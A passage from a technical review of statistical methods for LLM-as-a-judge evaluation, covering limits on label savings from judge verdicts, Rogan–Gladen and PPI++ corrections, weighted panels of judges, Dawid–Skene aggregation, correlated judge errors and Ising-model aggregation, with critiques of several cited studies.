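For task A, ρ² is 0.45, so adding judge verdicts to the 200 human labels could give at most the precision of about 360 human labels. With 1,000 verdicts, the precision is equivalent to about 320 labels.

Under their main theorem, ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels, because a strong model makes few errors and a judge that is wrong about as often as the model has trouble identifying them. Suppose a model is right on 90% of items and the judge agrees with the human labels on 90%. If all the judge's mistakes are false rejections, using the judge has the same effect as having 1.8 times as many human labels. If half are false rejections and half are false approvals, the factor is 1.25. If all are false approvals, the judge approves everything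 and saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to its bias. A judge with an agreement rate of 0.88 can give a raw score up to 0.12 too high or too low. It can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is a classifier grading better classifiers, which get every item right that it does, plus others. Each additional correct answer counts as a disagreement with the judge, so the best classifier gets the lowest score. In a less extreme test, using Llama-3-70B's answers as the labels for MMLU badly scrambled the order of the top ten models, even though its accuracy was 79%.

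In the experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the judges rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it evaluates, so better judges don't remove the limit if the evaluated models improve as well.

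Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Rogan–Gladen. They compare using a fixed number of human labels for calibration with using them to score the model directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for calibration to be better, and even at 0.90 it is better only when the true score is between 0.17 and 0.83. For the invented reviewer, calibration is not better at any true score. At a true score of 0.78, its 200 calibration labels are as useful as about 160 labels used for direct scoring.

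They also tested seven LLMs, including Claude-Opus-4.6, as judges of Alpaca-13B's answers on Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, even though the judges are far more capable than Alpaca-13B. One possible explanation is that users' votes partly reflect taste, which limits how well any judge can predict them. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

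### Limits on the judge's error rates

The bound on label savings applies to unbiased estimators. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in return for less variance. They maximise the same partly labelled likelihood with a single prevalence, but restrict each of the judge's two error rates to a 75% interval from its Beta posterior, with a uniform prior. For task A, these intervals would allow a sensitivity between 0.91 and 0.96 and a specificity between 0.62 and 0.76.

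The limits often have no effect. With an approval rate of 0.80 on the new items, the unconstrained estimates of both error rates already lie within the ranges. With an approval rate of 0.60, fitting a single prevalence lowered the sensitivity estimate to 0.88 and raised the specificity estimate to 0.83, both outside the ranges. The limits would then lower the estimated share of good items from 0.65 to 0.60, still far from Rogan–Gladen's 0.47, because the model uses the same prevalence for old and new items.

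Shen and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, they estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified comments, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. In SafeRLHF, a set of conversations with safety labels, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and other strong methods, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels.

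A stratified version gave a larger improvement. It groups the items by the judge's confidence, estimates a prevalence and two error rates in each group, and averages the results. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when there were few labels. Much of the gain probably comes from using the judge's confidence, which a plain yes/no verdict leaves out.

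If such limits are wrong, the bias remains however much data is collected, so the unconstrained estimate eventually becomes more accurate. The theory covers only error rates fixed in advance at single values. Under this theory, when 5% of a model's answers fail, a wrong value for the rate of false alarms causes 19 times as much bias as an equally wrong value for the rate of detected failures. In practice, the intervals come from the same labels that enter the likelihood, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover this double use.

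### Comparing two models with one calibration set

With Rogan–Gladen, unlike PPI++, a developer can estimate the judge's error rates once and score any number of new models without further human labels, provided those rates are the same for every model. The bound of Dorner and colleagues doesn't apply to this saving, because the saving comes from assuming that the error rates are the same across models.

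Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when the assumption is false. With a shared calibration set, the estimated difference between two models is the difference between their approval rates divided by J. Any estimator that shares calibration in this way has to divide by J, and PPI++ turns into Rogan–Gladen if one tries it. Suppose that the error rates come from model B but the judge treats model A differently. In large samples, the bias in A's score is

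[π_A × (q1 for A − q1 for B) − (1 − π_A) × (q0 for A − q0 for B)] / (J for B)

where π_A is A's true score. A judge with a low J therefore magnifies even a modest difference in its error rates.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge.

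| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

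In biology, Gemma was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction made it look far worse, and the interval for the difference was well away from zero. The judge approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. According to the bias formula, Gemma's score should be about 0.46 too low. The estimate was 0.24, against a true accuracy of 0.77.

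Separate calibration removed the confident error but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly estimated the direction of the difference but overestimated its size, and with twice as many labels its interval excluded the true difference. Since PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is this weak, the calibration questions may have favoured Gemma more than the test questions did.

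A Gemma 4 judge did not favor Gemma 3, a model from its own family. It approved 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 97.5% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, because the judges had to assess whether the reasoning was sound, whereas the reference label depended only on the final answer. Measured sensitivity would be low for a model that often reaches the right answer through poor reasoning. The cause does not matter when correcting scores, because the error rates still differ between the models.

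### Do the error rates transfer?

All these corrections assume that the judge's error pattern on the calibration set also holds for the new items and for each model judged. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. PPI requires its average error to stay the same, but that can change with the mix of labels even if sensitivity and specificity don't. If the developer draws the calibration items at random from the items to be scored, separately for each model, both conditions hold by design, and PPI++ or the joint likelihood is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is useful mainly when the calibration set is older or has a different mix of labels.

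Replacing the judge is easier than replacing the model it grades, because a developer can run a new judge on the existing calibration items without new human labels. A new model produces new answers, and the old labels don't measure how accurately the judge grades them.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could change the judge's error rates. They suggest estimating a separate confusion matrix for each group, such as short and long responses, correcting within groups, and averaging the results. This leaves fewer labels for each matrix, and it only helps with differences the developer has thought of.

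Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. In biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which would have been a clear warning. In mathematics the interval included zero, running from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction still led to a confident conclusion that two practically equal models differed.

The check needs many labels to be informative. With 200 labels for each of two models, and the same counts as in task A, the standard error of the difference in J is about 0.10, so a true difference of 0.19 would go unnoticed about half the time. A difference of 0.10 in specificity alone would usually go unnoticed, but for a model with a true score of 0.75 it would shift the comparison by about 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences developers want to measure.

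## Panels of LLM judges with some labelled items

Developers often ask several LLMs to judge the same item and take the majority verdict. If a calibration set shows how accurate each judge is, they can give more weight to the more accurate judges. Under the one-coin model, Bayes' rule gives these weights.

### From accuracies to voting weights

Suppose that "approve" and "reject" are equally common as true labels and that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. A judge with accuracy a approves a good item with probability a and a bad one with probability 1 − a. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that the item is good by a/(1 − a), and each rejection divides the odds by the same number. On a log scale the factors become terms in a sum:

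log-odds that the item is good = [sum of log(a/(1 − a)) over judges who approve] − [sum of log(a/(1 − a)) over judges who reject]

If the true labels aren't equally common, the prior log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), go into the sum as well.

Three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first judge approves an item and the other two reject it, the log-odds that the item is good are 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39. This corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80, although the majority verdict is to reject. It would take six judges with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first judge. Over many items, the majority vote of these three judges is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%.

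The weighted vote has the same accuracy as the first judge alone because it always follows that judge. The two weaker judges only change how confident we should be. The first judge is right with probability 0.95 when both agree with it, 0.90 when they split, and 0.80 when both disagree with it. Using these probabilities improves the log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the true label). Log loss is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for a predictor that always answers 0.5. It is 0.325 for the first judge alone, with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 0.311 for all three judges.

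A judge with an accuracy below 0.5 gets a negative weight. At an accuracy of 0.3 the weight is −0.85, so an approval is evidence that the item is bad, and it is exactly as strong as a rejection from a judge with an accuracy of 0.7. Only a judge at 0.5 contributes nothing. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves a bound on the weighted vote's error rate that has the same symmetry:

error rate ≤ ½ × [product over judges of 2√(a(1 − a))]

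Every judge with an accuracy other than 0.5 lowers the bound. For the three judges above, the bound is 0.29 but their actual error rate is 0.10, so the bound is more useful for showing which judges help than for predicting performance.

If the model gives a judge separate sensitivity and specificity, the weight of its verdict depends on whether it approves or rejects. The invented reviewer on task A has an accuracy of 0.88, so the one-coin model gives either verdict a weight of 1.99. Its sensitivity is 0.94 and its specificity is 0.70, so an approval has a weight of log(0.94/0.30), or 1.14, and a rejection has a weight of log(0.70/0.06), or 2.46. Rejections are much stronger evidence because the reviewer approves 30% of bad items but rejects only 6% of good ones.

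### Weights from a small calibration set

Twelve matches out of 12 would give a judge an infinite weight. Li avoids this by giving each accuracy a uniform prior and averaging over its Beta posterior. For a judge with c matches on n labelled items, the weight becomes

log[(c + 1)/(n − c + 1)]

For 12 out of 12 this is 2.56. For the 176 matches out of 200 on task A, it is 1.96 instead of 1.99.

The prior doesn't prevent a small sample from giving a weight the wrong sign. Two matches out of five give a weight of −0.29, so the panel would count the judge's approvals as evidence against an item, although one more match would have made the weight positive. A judge with a true accuracy of 0.6 has a 13% chance of matching fewer than half of 20 labelled items, and a 2% chance with 100 items. Li's theory favours reversing the votes of judges that are worse than chance, but in practice Li advises removing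 a judge if its accuracy is more than two standard errors below 0.5. Removing it is safer if the low score comes from a broken prompt or badly parsed answers, since such errors may not recur in the same form.

### All the judges, or only the best ones?

A common way to use calibration labels is to keep the most accurate judges and drop the rest. Li argues that developers who want reliable probabilities should usually keep the whole panel and correct its probabilities afterwards. In theory, more judges cannot hurt if developers know the true probability of each label for every combination of votes. The two weak judges above, for example, reduced the log loss without improving the accuracy. The experiments test whether the result holds when developers have to estimate everything from a limited number of labels.

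Each item in the four benchmarks is a pair of responses, with a label recording which one is better. Many of the judges are reward models, which score each response numerically, and the rest are LLMs that give a verdict.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 |

Li split each benchmark into two random halves 100 times, using one half as the calibration set and the other for testing. The weighted vote gives a probability p for each pair. A procedure called beta calibration then replaces p with q, where

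log(q/(1 − q)) = u log p − v log(1 − p) + w

Li fitted u, v and w to the calibration labels, with a light penalty that pulls them towards u = v = 1 and w = 0, the values that leave p unchanged.

The table gives log losses before and after this recalibration, but accuracies only from before it. The accuracies come from a separate run that used all the calibration labels to set the weights. The run for the log losses kept 30% of those labels for the recalibration step.

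| Method | JudgeBench accuracy | Log loss before | Log loss after | RewardBench accuracy | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 0.568 | 0.023 | 90.2% | 0.348 | 0.020 |
| Dawid–Skene, fitted by EM | 70.9% | 1.682 | 0.014 | 92.7% | 0.470 | 0.006 |
| One-coin, all judges | 73.9% | 1.218 | 0.016 | 93.6% | 0.411 | 0.006 |
| One-coin, best 3 | 80.3% | 0.497 | 0.019 | 95.7% | 0.200 | 0.008 |
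| One-coin, best 5 | 79.3% | 0.583 | 0.019 | 95.9% | 0.214 | 0.007 |

Before recalibration, the small panels are clearly better on both measures. On JudgeBench, the full panel with the one-coin model has a log loss of 1.218, much worse than answering 0.5 every time, and Dawid–Skene's is even higher. The one-coin model is badly overconfident because it adds up dozens of votes as if the judges' errors were independent. If 38 judges with an accuracy of 0.7 split 27 to 11, the model gives odds of nearly 800,000 to 1 for the majority's choice. In 87% of the JudgeBench pairs, it gave one response a probability above 0.9, but only 77.7% of those verdicts were right.

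After recalibration, the full panel instead has a lower log loss than the best three or the best five judges on all four benchmarks. Among the larger selections, only the best ten on LLMBar do better than the full panel, and only slightly. Dawid–Skene and the one-coin model become practically equal, and Li finds no significant difference between them. Recalibration also seems to need very few labels. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss is 0.567 with 20 labels and 0.018 with 30.

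### Why the recalibrated results are not convincing

Better confidence estimates alone cannot explain the log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench. When a predictor chooses the wrong response, it has given the right one a probability of at most 0.5, so each error adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. An average of 0.016 means the recalibrated panel is wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs, so it must be more than 97% accurate, although the votes it is based on were 73.9% accurate.

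Li's appendices confirm the jump, reporting an accuracy of 99.9% or 100% for the recalibrated one-coin panel on JudgeBench, depending on how the labels were divided. Majority vote rises from 70.4% to 100%. The accuracy could not have risen this much unless the verdict changed on about a quarter of the pairs. Li nevertheless takes the fact that recalibration hardly changes the ranking of items by score as a sign that it leaves the underlying decisions alone.

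Recalibration can reach 100% accuracy only if all pairs with the same vote share have the same label, which is close to impossible when the labels are balanced. Suppose the order of the two responses is random. Among pairs where 30% of the judges prefer the first response, the first will be better in some cases and the second in others. Recalibration uses only the vote share, so it has to give all these pairs the same verdict and will get some of them wrong.

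The likely explanation is that nearly every label in the data has the same value. Li never states the balance of the labels, but several details point this way:

- Two more flexible recalibration methods have a log loss of 0.001 on every benchmark, and Li reports that they collapse different scores into one. Li limits all probabilities to the range 0.001 to 0.999, so 0.001 is the lowest log loss possible. A constant prediction can reach it only if practically every test label is the same. On JudgeBench, a single pair in 350 with the other label would raise the log loss to about 0.02.
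- Li dismisses those results as memorisation of the calibration set. Memorisation would not produce nearly perfect predictions on the other half of the data.
- The recalibrated probabilities in Li's reliability diagrams, which compare predicted with observed frequencies, are all above 0.8. With balanced labels, about half of them should be close to 0.

This could have happened if the data recorded each vote as correct or incorrect instead of as a preference for the first or second response. The "true label" would then be "correct" for every pair, and recalibration could answer "correct" every time by making w large, without learning anything about the responses. Li checked that the method fails when random labels replace the real ones, but random labels are balanced, so that check would not reveal the problem.

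The results for different label budgets fit this explanation. The table gives the full panel's log loss after two kinds of recalibration. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by a single number, which makes the panel less confident without changing its verdict.

| Calibration labels | Method | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beta calibration | 0.567 | 0.288 | 0.558 | 0.431 |
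| 20 | Temperature scaling | 0.567 | 0.288 | 0.558 | 0.431 |
| 30 | Beta calibration | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| 30 | Temperature scaling | 0.561 | 0.263 | 0.536 | 0.400 |
| 150 | Beta calibration | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 150 | Temperature scaling | 0.547 | 0.233 | 0.521 | 0.376 |

With 20 labels, the two methods have identical results on all four benchmarks. Li says the results improve suddenly at 30 labels because that is enough data to determine the three parameters of beta calibration. It seems more likely that the program used temperature scaling below some minimum number of labels and beta calibration above it. Either way, 30 labels would be plenty to learn that the answer is always the same.

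Temperature scaling cannot learn a constant answer, so its results are probably a better guide to what recalibration can do for these panels. With 150 labels, it reduces the full panel's log loss on JudgeBench from about 1.22 to 0.55 but leaves accuracy at 73.9%. Without any recalibration, the best three judges have log losses of 0.50 on JudgeBench, 0.20 on RewardBench and 0.52 on RewardBench 2. They do better than the full panel with temperature scaling on the first two and equally well on the third, so these figures give no reason to prefer the full panel. The case for selecting judges is even stronger on accuracy. The best of JudgeBench's 32 original judges was right on about 84% of pairs, though the labels are needed to identify it. In Berti-Equille's experiments, using 20 labels to pick the best agent also often beat combining all the agents' votes.

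Li's theoretical argument is still correct, and weak judges should improve the probabilities when there are many labels and the judges' errors differ. The experiment would be easy to repeat with the order of the responses shuffled and with labels that record which position held the better response.

### What EM can do without labels

The uncalibrated rows of Li's first comparison suggest a modest benefit from knowing the judges' accuracies. The one-coin panel, whose weights come from reference labels, is 3.0 percentage points more accurate than Dawid–Skene on JudgeBench and 0.9 points more accurate on RewardBench. Even this comparison is uncertain, because a Dawid–Skene model with separate error rates for each label would be affected if one label hardly ever occurs.

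In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) tried the ordinary Dawid–Skene model on panels of small LLMs in three tasks: spotting made-up claims in dialogues, checking answers to misleading questions, and predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Dawid–Skene was more accurate than majority vote on all three.

They describe the methods as reference-free, but on two of the tasks they used a few labelled examples to find and remove judges that did no better than guessing. This left eight of the original ten judges on one task and nine on the other. EM therefore started from a panel in which the judges were mostly right, which it needs to resolve label switching.

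AGORA, the method with a horseshoe prior, is meant to make unsupervised weighting work on small evaluation sets. Ahn uses EM to fit a model in which each item has a hidden quality. In this model, each judge has thresholds between the points of the rating scale and a discrimination parameter, which measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality.

On a five-point scale, AGORA has five parameters per judge, while a confusion matrix has 25 cells. With five judges and 50 summaries, 86% of the cells contain fewer than five observations, so Dawid–Skene has little data for estimating them. The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings for 30 random panels of five judges, each rating 50 items.

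| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.442 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.501 | 0.703 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.518 | 0.718 | 0.442 |

With this little data, Dawid–Skene does worse than a plain average of the judges' ratings, and AGORA does only slightly better than that average. Weighting matters much more if some judges are useless. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436 for the plain average and from 0.533 to 0.469 for Dawid–Skene. For AGORA, it stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

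AGORA's weights can usually separate good judges from bad ones without labels. Across 14 judges, the rank correlation between these weights and the judges' agreement with human ratings was 0.65 for summaries, 0.82 for dialogue and 0.66 for translation. These correlations are high enough to flag suspect judges, but the method relies on the better judges agreeing with each other. If several judges share a bias, AGORA may give them too much weight.

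One of Ahn's experiments does show a benefit from labels. Ahn used human ratings on a quarter of the items to choose the five judges that agreed best with people, then used AGORA to combine those judges' ratings on the remaining items. The resulting correlation was 0.015 to 0.046 higher than the best single judge's at every sample size. It was also higher than AGORA's correlation on a more mixed panel that included the same best judge, in all eight combinations of benchmark and sample size. The labels helped to choose the judges and EM helped to weight them, but Ahn didn't test whether the same labels could have set the weights directly.

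### Using labels to anchor EM

Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used hand-coded labels to start the EM algorithm. They collected 35,278 code comments in which developers mention using AI, to classify them by type of task, such as writing new code or fixing a bug. Two LLMs classified every comment and gave the same answer for 67% of them. For the rest, the researchers used a Dawid–Skene model to choose between the two answers. They had also coded 500 comments by hand, and took the model's initial prevalences and confusion matrices from 400 of these.

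Unsupervised consensus cannot settle such disagreements with only two annotators. With seven possible answers, including "false positive" for comments that don't really refer to AI use, the model has 90 free parameters but only 48 independent frequencies to fit, so the result depends on where EM starts. The human labels provided a sensible starting point, and a prior that favoured correct answers also helped.

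On the 100 comments held back for testing, the model's agreement with the human labels, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.70 for the type of task and 0.81 for the type of help the AI gave. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and is less affected than kappa when one label dominates. Before the two human annotators resolved their differences, their agreement with each other was 0.76 for the type of task and 0.66 for the type of help. The model's scores are respectable, but they are for the anchored model only, so they don't show how much the anchoring helped or whether one of the LLMs alone would have done as well.

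The results on the full dataset suggest that the anchoring was too weak. Only 20 of the 500 hand-coded comments (4%, 95% interval 3% to 6%) were about improving existing code, but the model's estimate for the full dataset is 15%. The share for fixing bugs falls from 5% to 1%. The hand-coded comments were a random sample of the full dataset, apart from some balancing between two programming languages, so the shares should be similar. Al Mujahid and colleagues interpret the first change as a sign that developers often use AI to improve code, but more likely the LLMs confused some categories and EM moved the prevalences away from the human estimates to fit the LLMs' answers.

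Another weakness is that the researchers had removed false positives from the hand-coded sample, so the 400 labels included none. The model still classified 7,697 comments as false positives, using error rates for that class that were not based on any human labels. The 100 test comments could not reveal mistakes in these classifications either.

A stronger form of anchoring would keep the 400 labelled comments in the likelihood with their labels fixed. That might not be enough when the unlabelled comments outnumber them by more than 80 to 1 and the model's assumptions are wrong. Another option is to estimate the confusion matrices from the labelled comments alone and use EM only for the prevalences, if at all.

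### Using labels to correct the consensus

Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, kept the unsupervised model and the human labels separate. Koomullil wanted to find out how much of the money that US foundations and charities gave to universities was for research. The grants' tax records contain 121,070 different descriptions of purpose, from "Cancer research" to "General support". Three LLMs and a rule-based classifier labelled each description as research, not research or unclear. Koomullil then fitted a Dawid–Skene model to these labels by EM to estimate the probability that each description was research.

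Three people then read a sample of 651 descriptions and jointly resolved the 152 cases where they disagreed about whether the purpose was research. Koomullil used this reference to recalibrate the Dawid–Skene probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, and tested the result on descriptions left out of the fit. The table weights each description by the money it represents, so the AUC is the chance that a random research dollar gets a higher probability than a random non-research dollar.

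| Method | Uses human labels | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | No | 0.238 | 0.990 |
| Dawid–Skene, recalibrated | Yes | 0.081 | 0.987 |
| Features of the text only | Yes | 0.137 | 0.973 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and features of the text | Yes | 0.090 | 0.988 |
| All four classifiers, Dawid–Skene and features of the text | Yes | 0.082 | 0.991 |

Here recalibration reduced the log loss by two thirds, and class imbalance cannot explain the reduction. About 13% of the money was for research, so a constant prediction of 0.13 would have a log loss of 0.39. Unlike in Li's results, the unsupervised consensus already separated the two groups well, ranking the descriptions almost perfectly, and the human labels corrected its confidence.

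The last row shows a regression model with 58 inputs, including the Dawid–Skene probabilities, each classifier's answers and keywords in the text. It did no better than recalibrating the Dawid–Skene probabilities. Its advantage over a model that used only one LLM and the text was 0.009 (interval −0.001 to 0.019). An organisation with several hundred human labels might therefore need only one LLM, although 651 labels are too few to rule out a small benefit from the others.

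Human labels mattered more for the total. Without them, Dawid–Skene gave $14.0 billion for research, and a version that allows some texts to be harder to classify than others gave $15.0 billion. The estimates from eight predictors ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After Koomullil corrected each estimate for the predictor's average error on the human-labelled sample, as in prediction-powered inference, they differed by at most $0.4 billion.

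The correction to the consensus depends on whose judgements are used as the reference. With the agreed readings, the estimated total is $13.5 billion, and its 95% interval includes the unsupervised estimate of $14.0 billion. With the first reader's labels alone, the estimated total is $11.3 billion, and its 95% interval excludes the unsupervised estimate. The choice of reference also affects which model looks best. Against the first reader's labels, the 58-input model was clearly better than the recalibrated Dawid–Skene probabilities, by 0.021 in log loss, because that reader's judgements were further from the classifiers' consensus.

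## When judges share errors or items differ in difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that judges' errors are independent given an item's true label, but LLM judges often fail on the same items. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

When every item has a reference label, shared errors don't change each judge's estimated error rates. They also make it easier to compare two judges on the same items, because an item that both get wrong cancels out of the difference in accuracy. For two judges with an accuracy of 0.88 on 200 items, the standard error of this difference is 0.033 if their errors are independent and 0.025 if they have a correlation of 0.4.

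The problems begin when developers combine votes or estimate accuracies without labels. In the earlier example, three annotators had accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the errors of annotators 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.3, their pairwise moment rises from 0.24 to 0.46, and the same calculation gives accuracies of 0.79, 0.92 and 0.78. Annotator 1, who is actually the most accurate, appears much worse than annotator 2 because the model treats every agreement between annotators 2 and 3 as evidence that both are right.

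### How many independent votes a panel contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Overuse of the label "contradiction" accounted for about half of the wrong answers on those items. All nine judges were right on another 290 items, so a unanimous verdict could be wrong up to 15% of the time (51 of 341). If errors were independent, a unanimous verdict from nine judges with accuracies of about two thirds would be more than 99% certain to be right.

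The usual summary is the effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or 2.6. The formula describes how much the panel's share of errors varies from item to item, so it measures how redundant the judges are. It does not give the probability that a label is correct given a particular set of votes.

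Using different models as judges helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. Its 21 judge configurations provided about as much information as 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed was enough to explain the shared errors.

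### Ising models

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add the dependence to the model. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j approves an item and 0 if it rejects it. For an item with true label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp([sum over j of hⱼ(y) × Jⱼ] + [sum over pairs j, k of Wⱼₖ(y) × Jⱼ × Jₖ])

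The h terms describe each judge's own tendency to approve. A positive coupling W makes two judges more likely to approve together, and a negative W makes this less likely. If every W is 0, the formula reduces to the two-class Dawid–Skene model. Physicists use the same form, called the Ising model, to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours.

If the couplings are the same for good and bad items, they cancel out of the odds. The log-odds that an item is good are then a weighted sum of the votes, as under independence, but the weights must account for the dependence. A developer with a calibration set can estimate these weights directly by logistic regression of the reference labels on the votes, which needs only seven parameters for six judges. If the couplings differ between good and bad items, the regression also needs products of pairs of votes.

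Suppose a panel has three judges, good and bad items are equally common, and judges 1 and 3 share training data and prompts. Judge 1 rejects an item that judges 2 and 3 approve. Under the independent model, the judges' individual error rates give the item a 0.968 probability of being good. Under the model with coupled errors, the probability is 0.038. The same votes can therefore justify opposite decisions in two panels with identical individual error rates. Under the independent model, this pattern of votes occurs on 7% of good items. In the coupled panel, it occurs on only 0.02% of good items and 0.5% of bad items.

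The example is extreme because Judges 1 and 3 approve more than 90% of the bad items and less than 30% of the good ones, and this pattern of votes appears about once in 400 items. The error rate over all eight patterns, calculated from the published probabilities, is 13.8% with the correct model and 16.2% with the independence model.

Balasubramanian and colleagues (ICML 2026) also prove that adding judges does not always fix the problem. In one of their theorems, every judge is better than chance on both good and bad items, but on some good items most of the panel votes to reject. If this happens on 10% of good items, and half of all items are good, the error rate of a vote that assumes independence approaches 5% as the panel grows. The best possible rule's error rate approaches zero, because the theorem assumes that these mistaken rejections have larger majorities than correct rejections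 of bad items, so the rule can use the size of the majority to tell them apart. If both kinds of rejection had the same vote shares, the best rule would fail too.

For a practical test, they used six LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct. They fitted the weighted vote and the Ising models by EM, without labels. The table gives accuracies averaged over 20 trials.

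| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Modelling the dependence gains 7 or 8 percentage points on each task. With six judges, the model with separate couplings has 43 parameters, compared with 13 under independence, so it needs plenty of data. Here it had 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items. The table does not include the best single judge or a vote weighted using reference labels. Part of the gain may come from avoiding the distorted accuracy estimates that EM produces when errors are correlated, which a calibration set would also prevent.

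### Counting related judges as one

Berti-Equille proposes a simpler correction that needs no estimate of the couplings. In a one-coin model, the correction divides each agent's contribution to the log-odds by the number of agents built on the same base model. Six agents built on Llama 3.2 then count together as about one vote. If the base models are unknown, the method can group agents that often give the same answer.

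On 160 MMLU questions, the six Llama agents were the largest group and the least accurate. Dawid–Skene gave the same answer as the plurality of this group on 98.8% of the questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. Dawid–Skene's accuracy was 0.500, compared with 0.624 for majority vote and 0.716 for the weighted model. The rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was −0.62 for Dawid–Skene and +0.94 for the model with agreement-based weights. On 10,000 questions, the base-model weights had a smaller advantage over majority vote, with an accuracy of 0.707 compared with 0.674.

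These weights usually help only when the largest group is not the most accurate. Berti-Equille repeated the MMLU comparison on hundreds of smaller panels drawn from the same agents. In random panels where the largest group was not the most accurate, the weights beat majority vote 98% of the time. When the largest group was the most accurate, they did worse than majority vote 84% of the time, because they discounted the votes that were most often right. Two statistics that can be computed without labels both failed to distinguish these cases. An Ising model might do better in principle, since it estimates the dependence instead of assuming it. An approximation to one scored 0.620 on the same questions, but this is weak evidence against the original method, which handles only two answers.

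A few labels resolve the uncertainty. On MMLU, picking the agent that was most accurate on five labelled questions beat using the base-model weights. Reference labels also let a developer measure the correlation between errors directly instead of guessing it from raw agreement.

### Asking one judge ten times

Developers with only one judge sometimes call it repeatedly on the same item and treat the calls as a panel of judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests this practice by calling each model ten times per item to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. It covers 42 settings, which combine seven open-weight models, three prompts and two sets of items, one balanced and one harder. On the balanced set, the correlation between two calls on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls gave as much information as 1.07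 to 1.81 independent calls.

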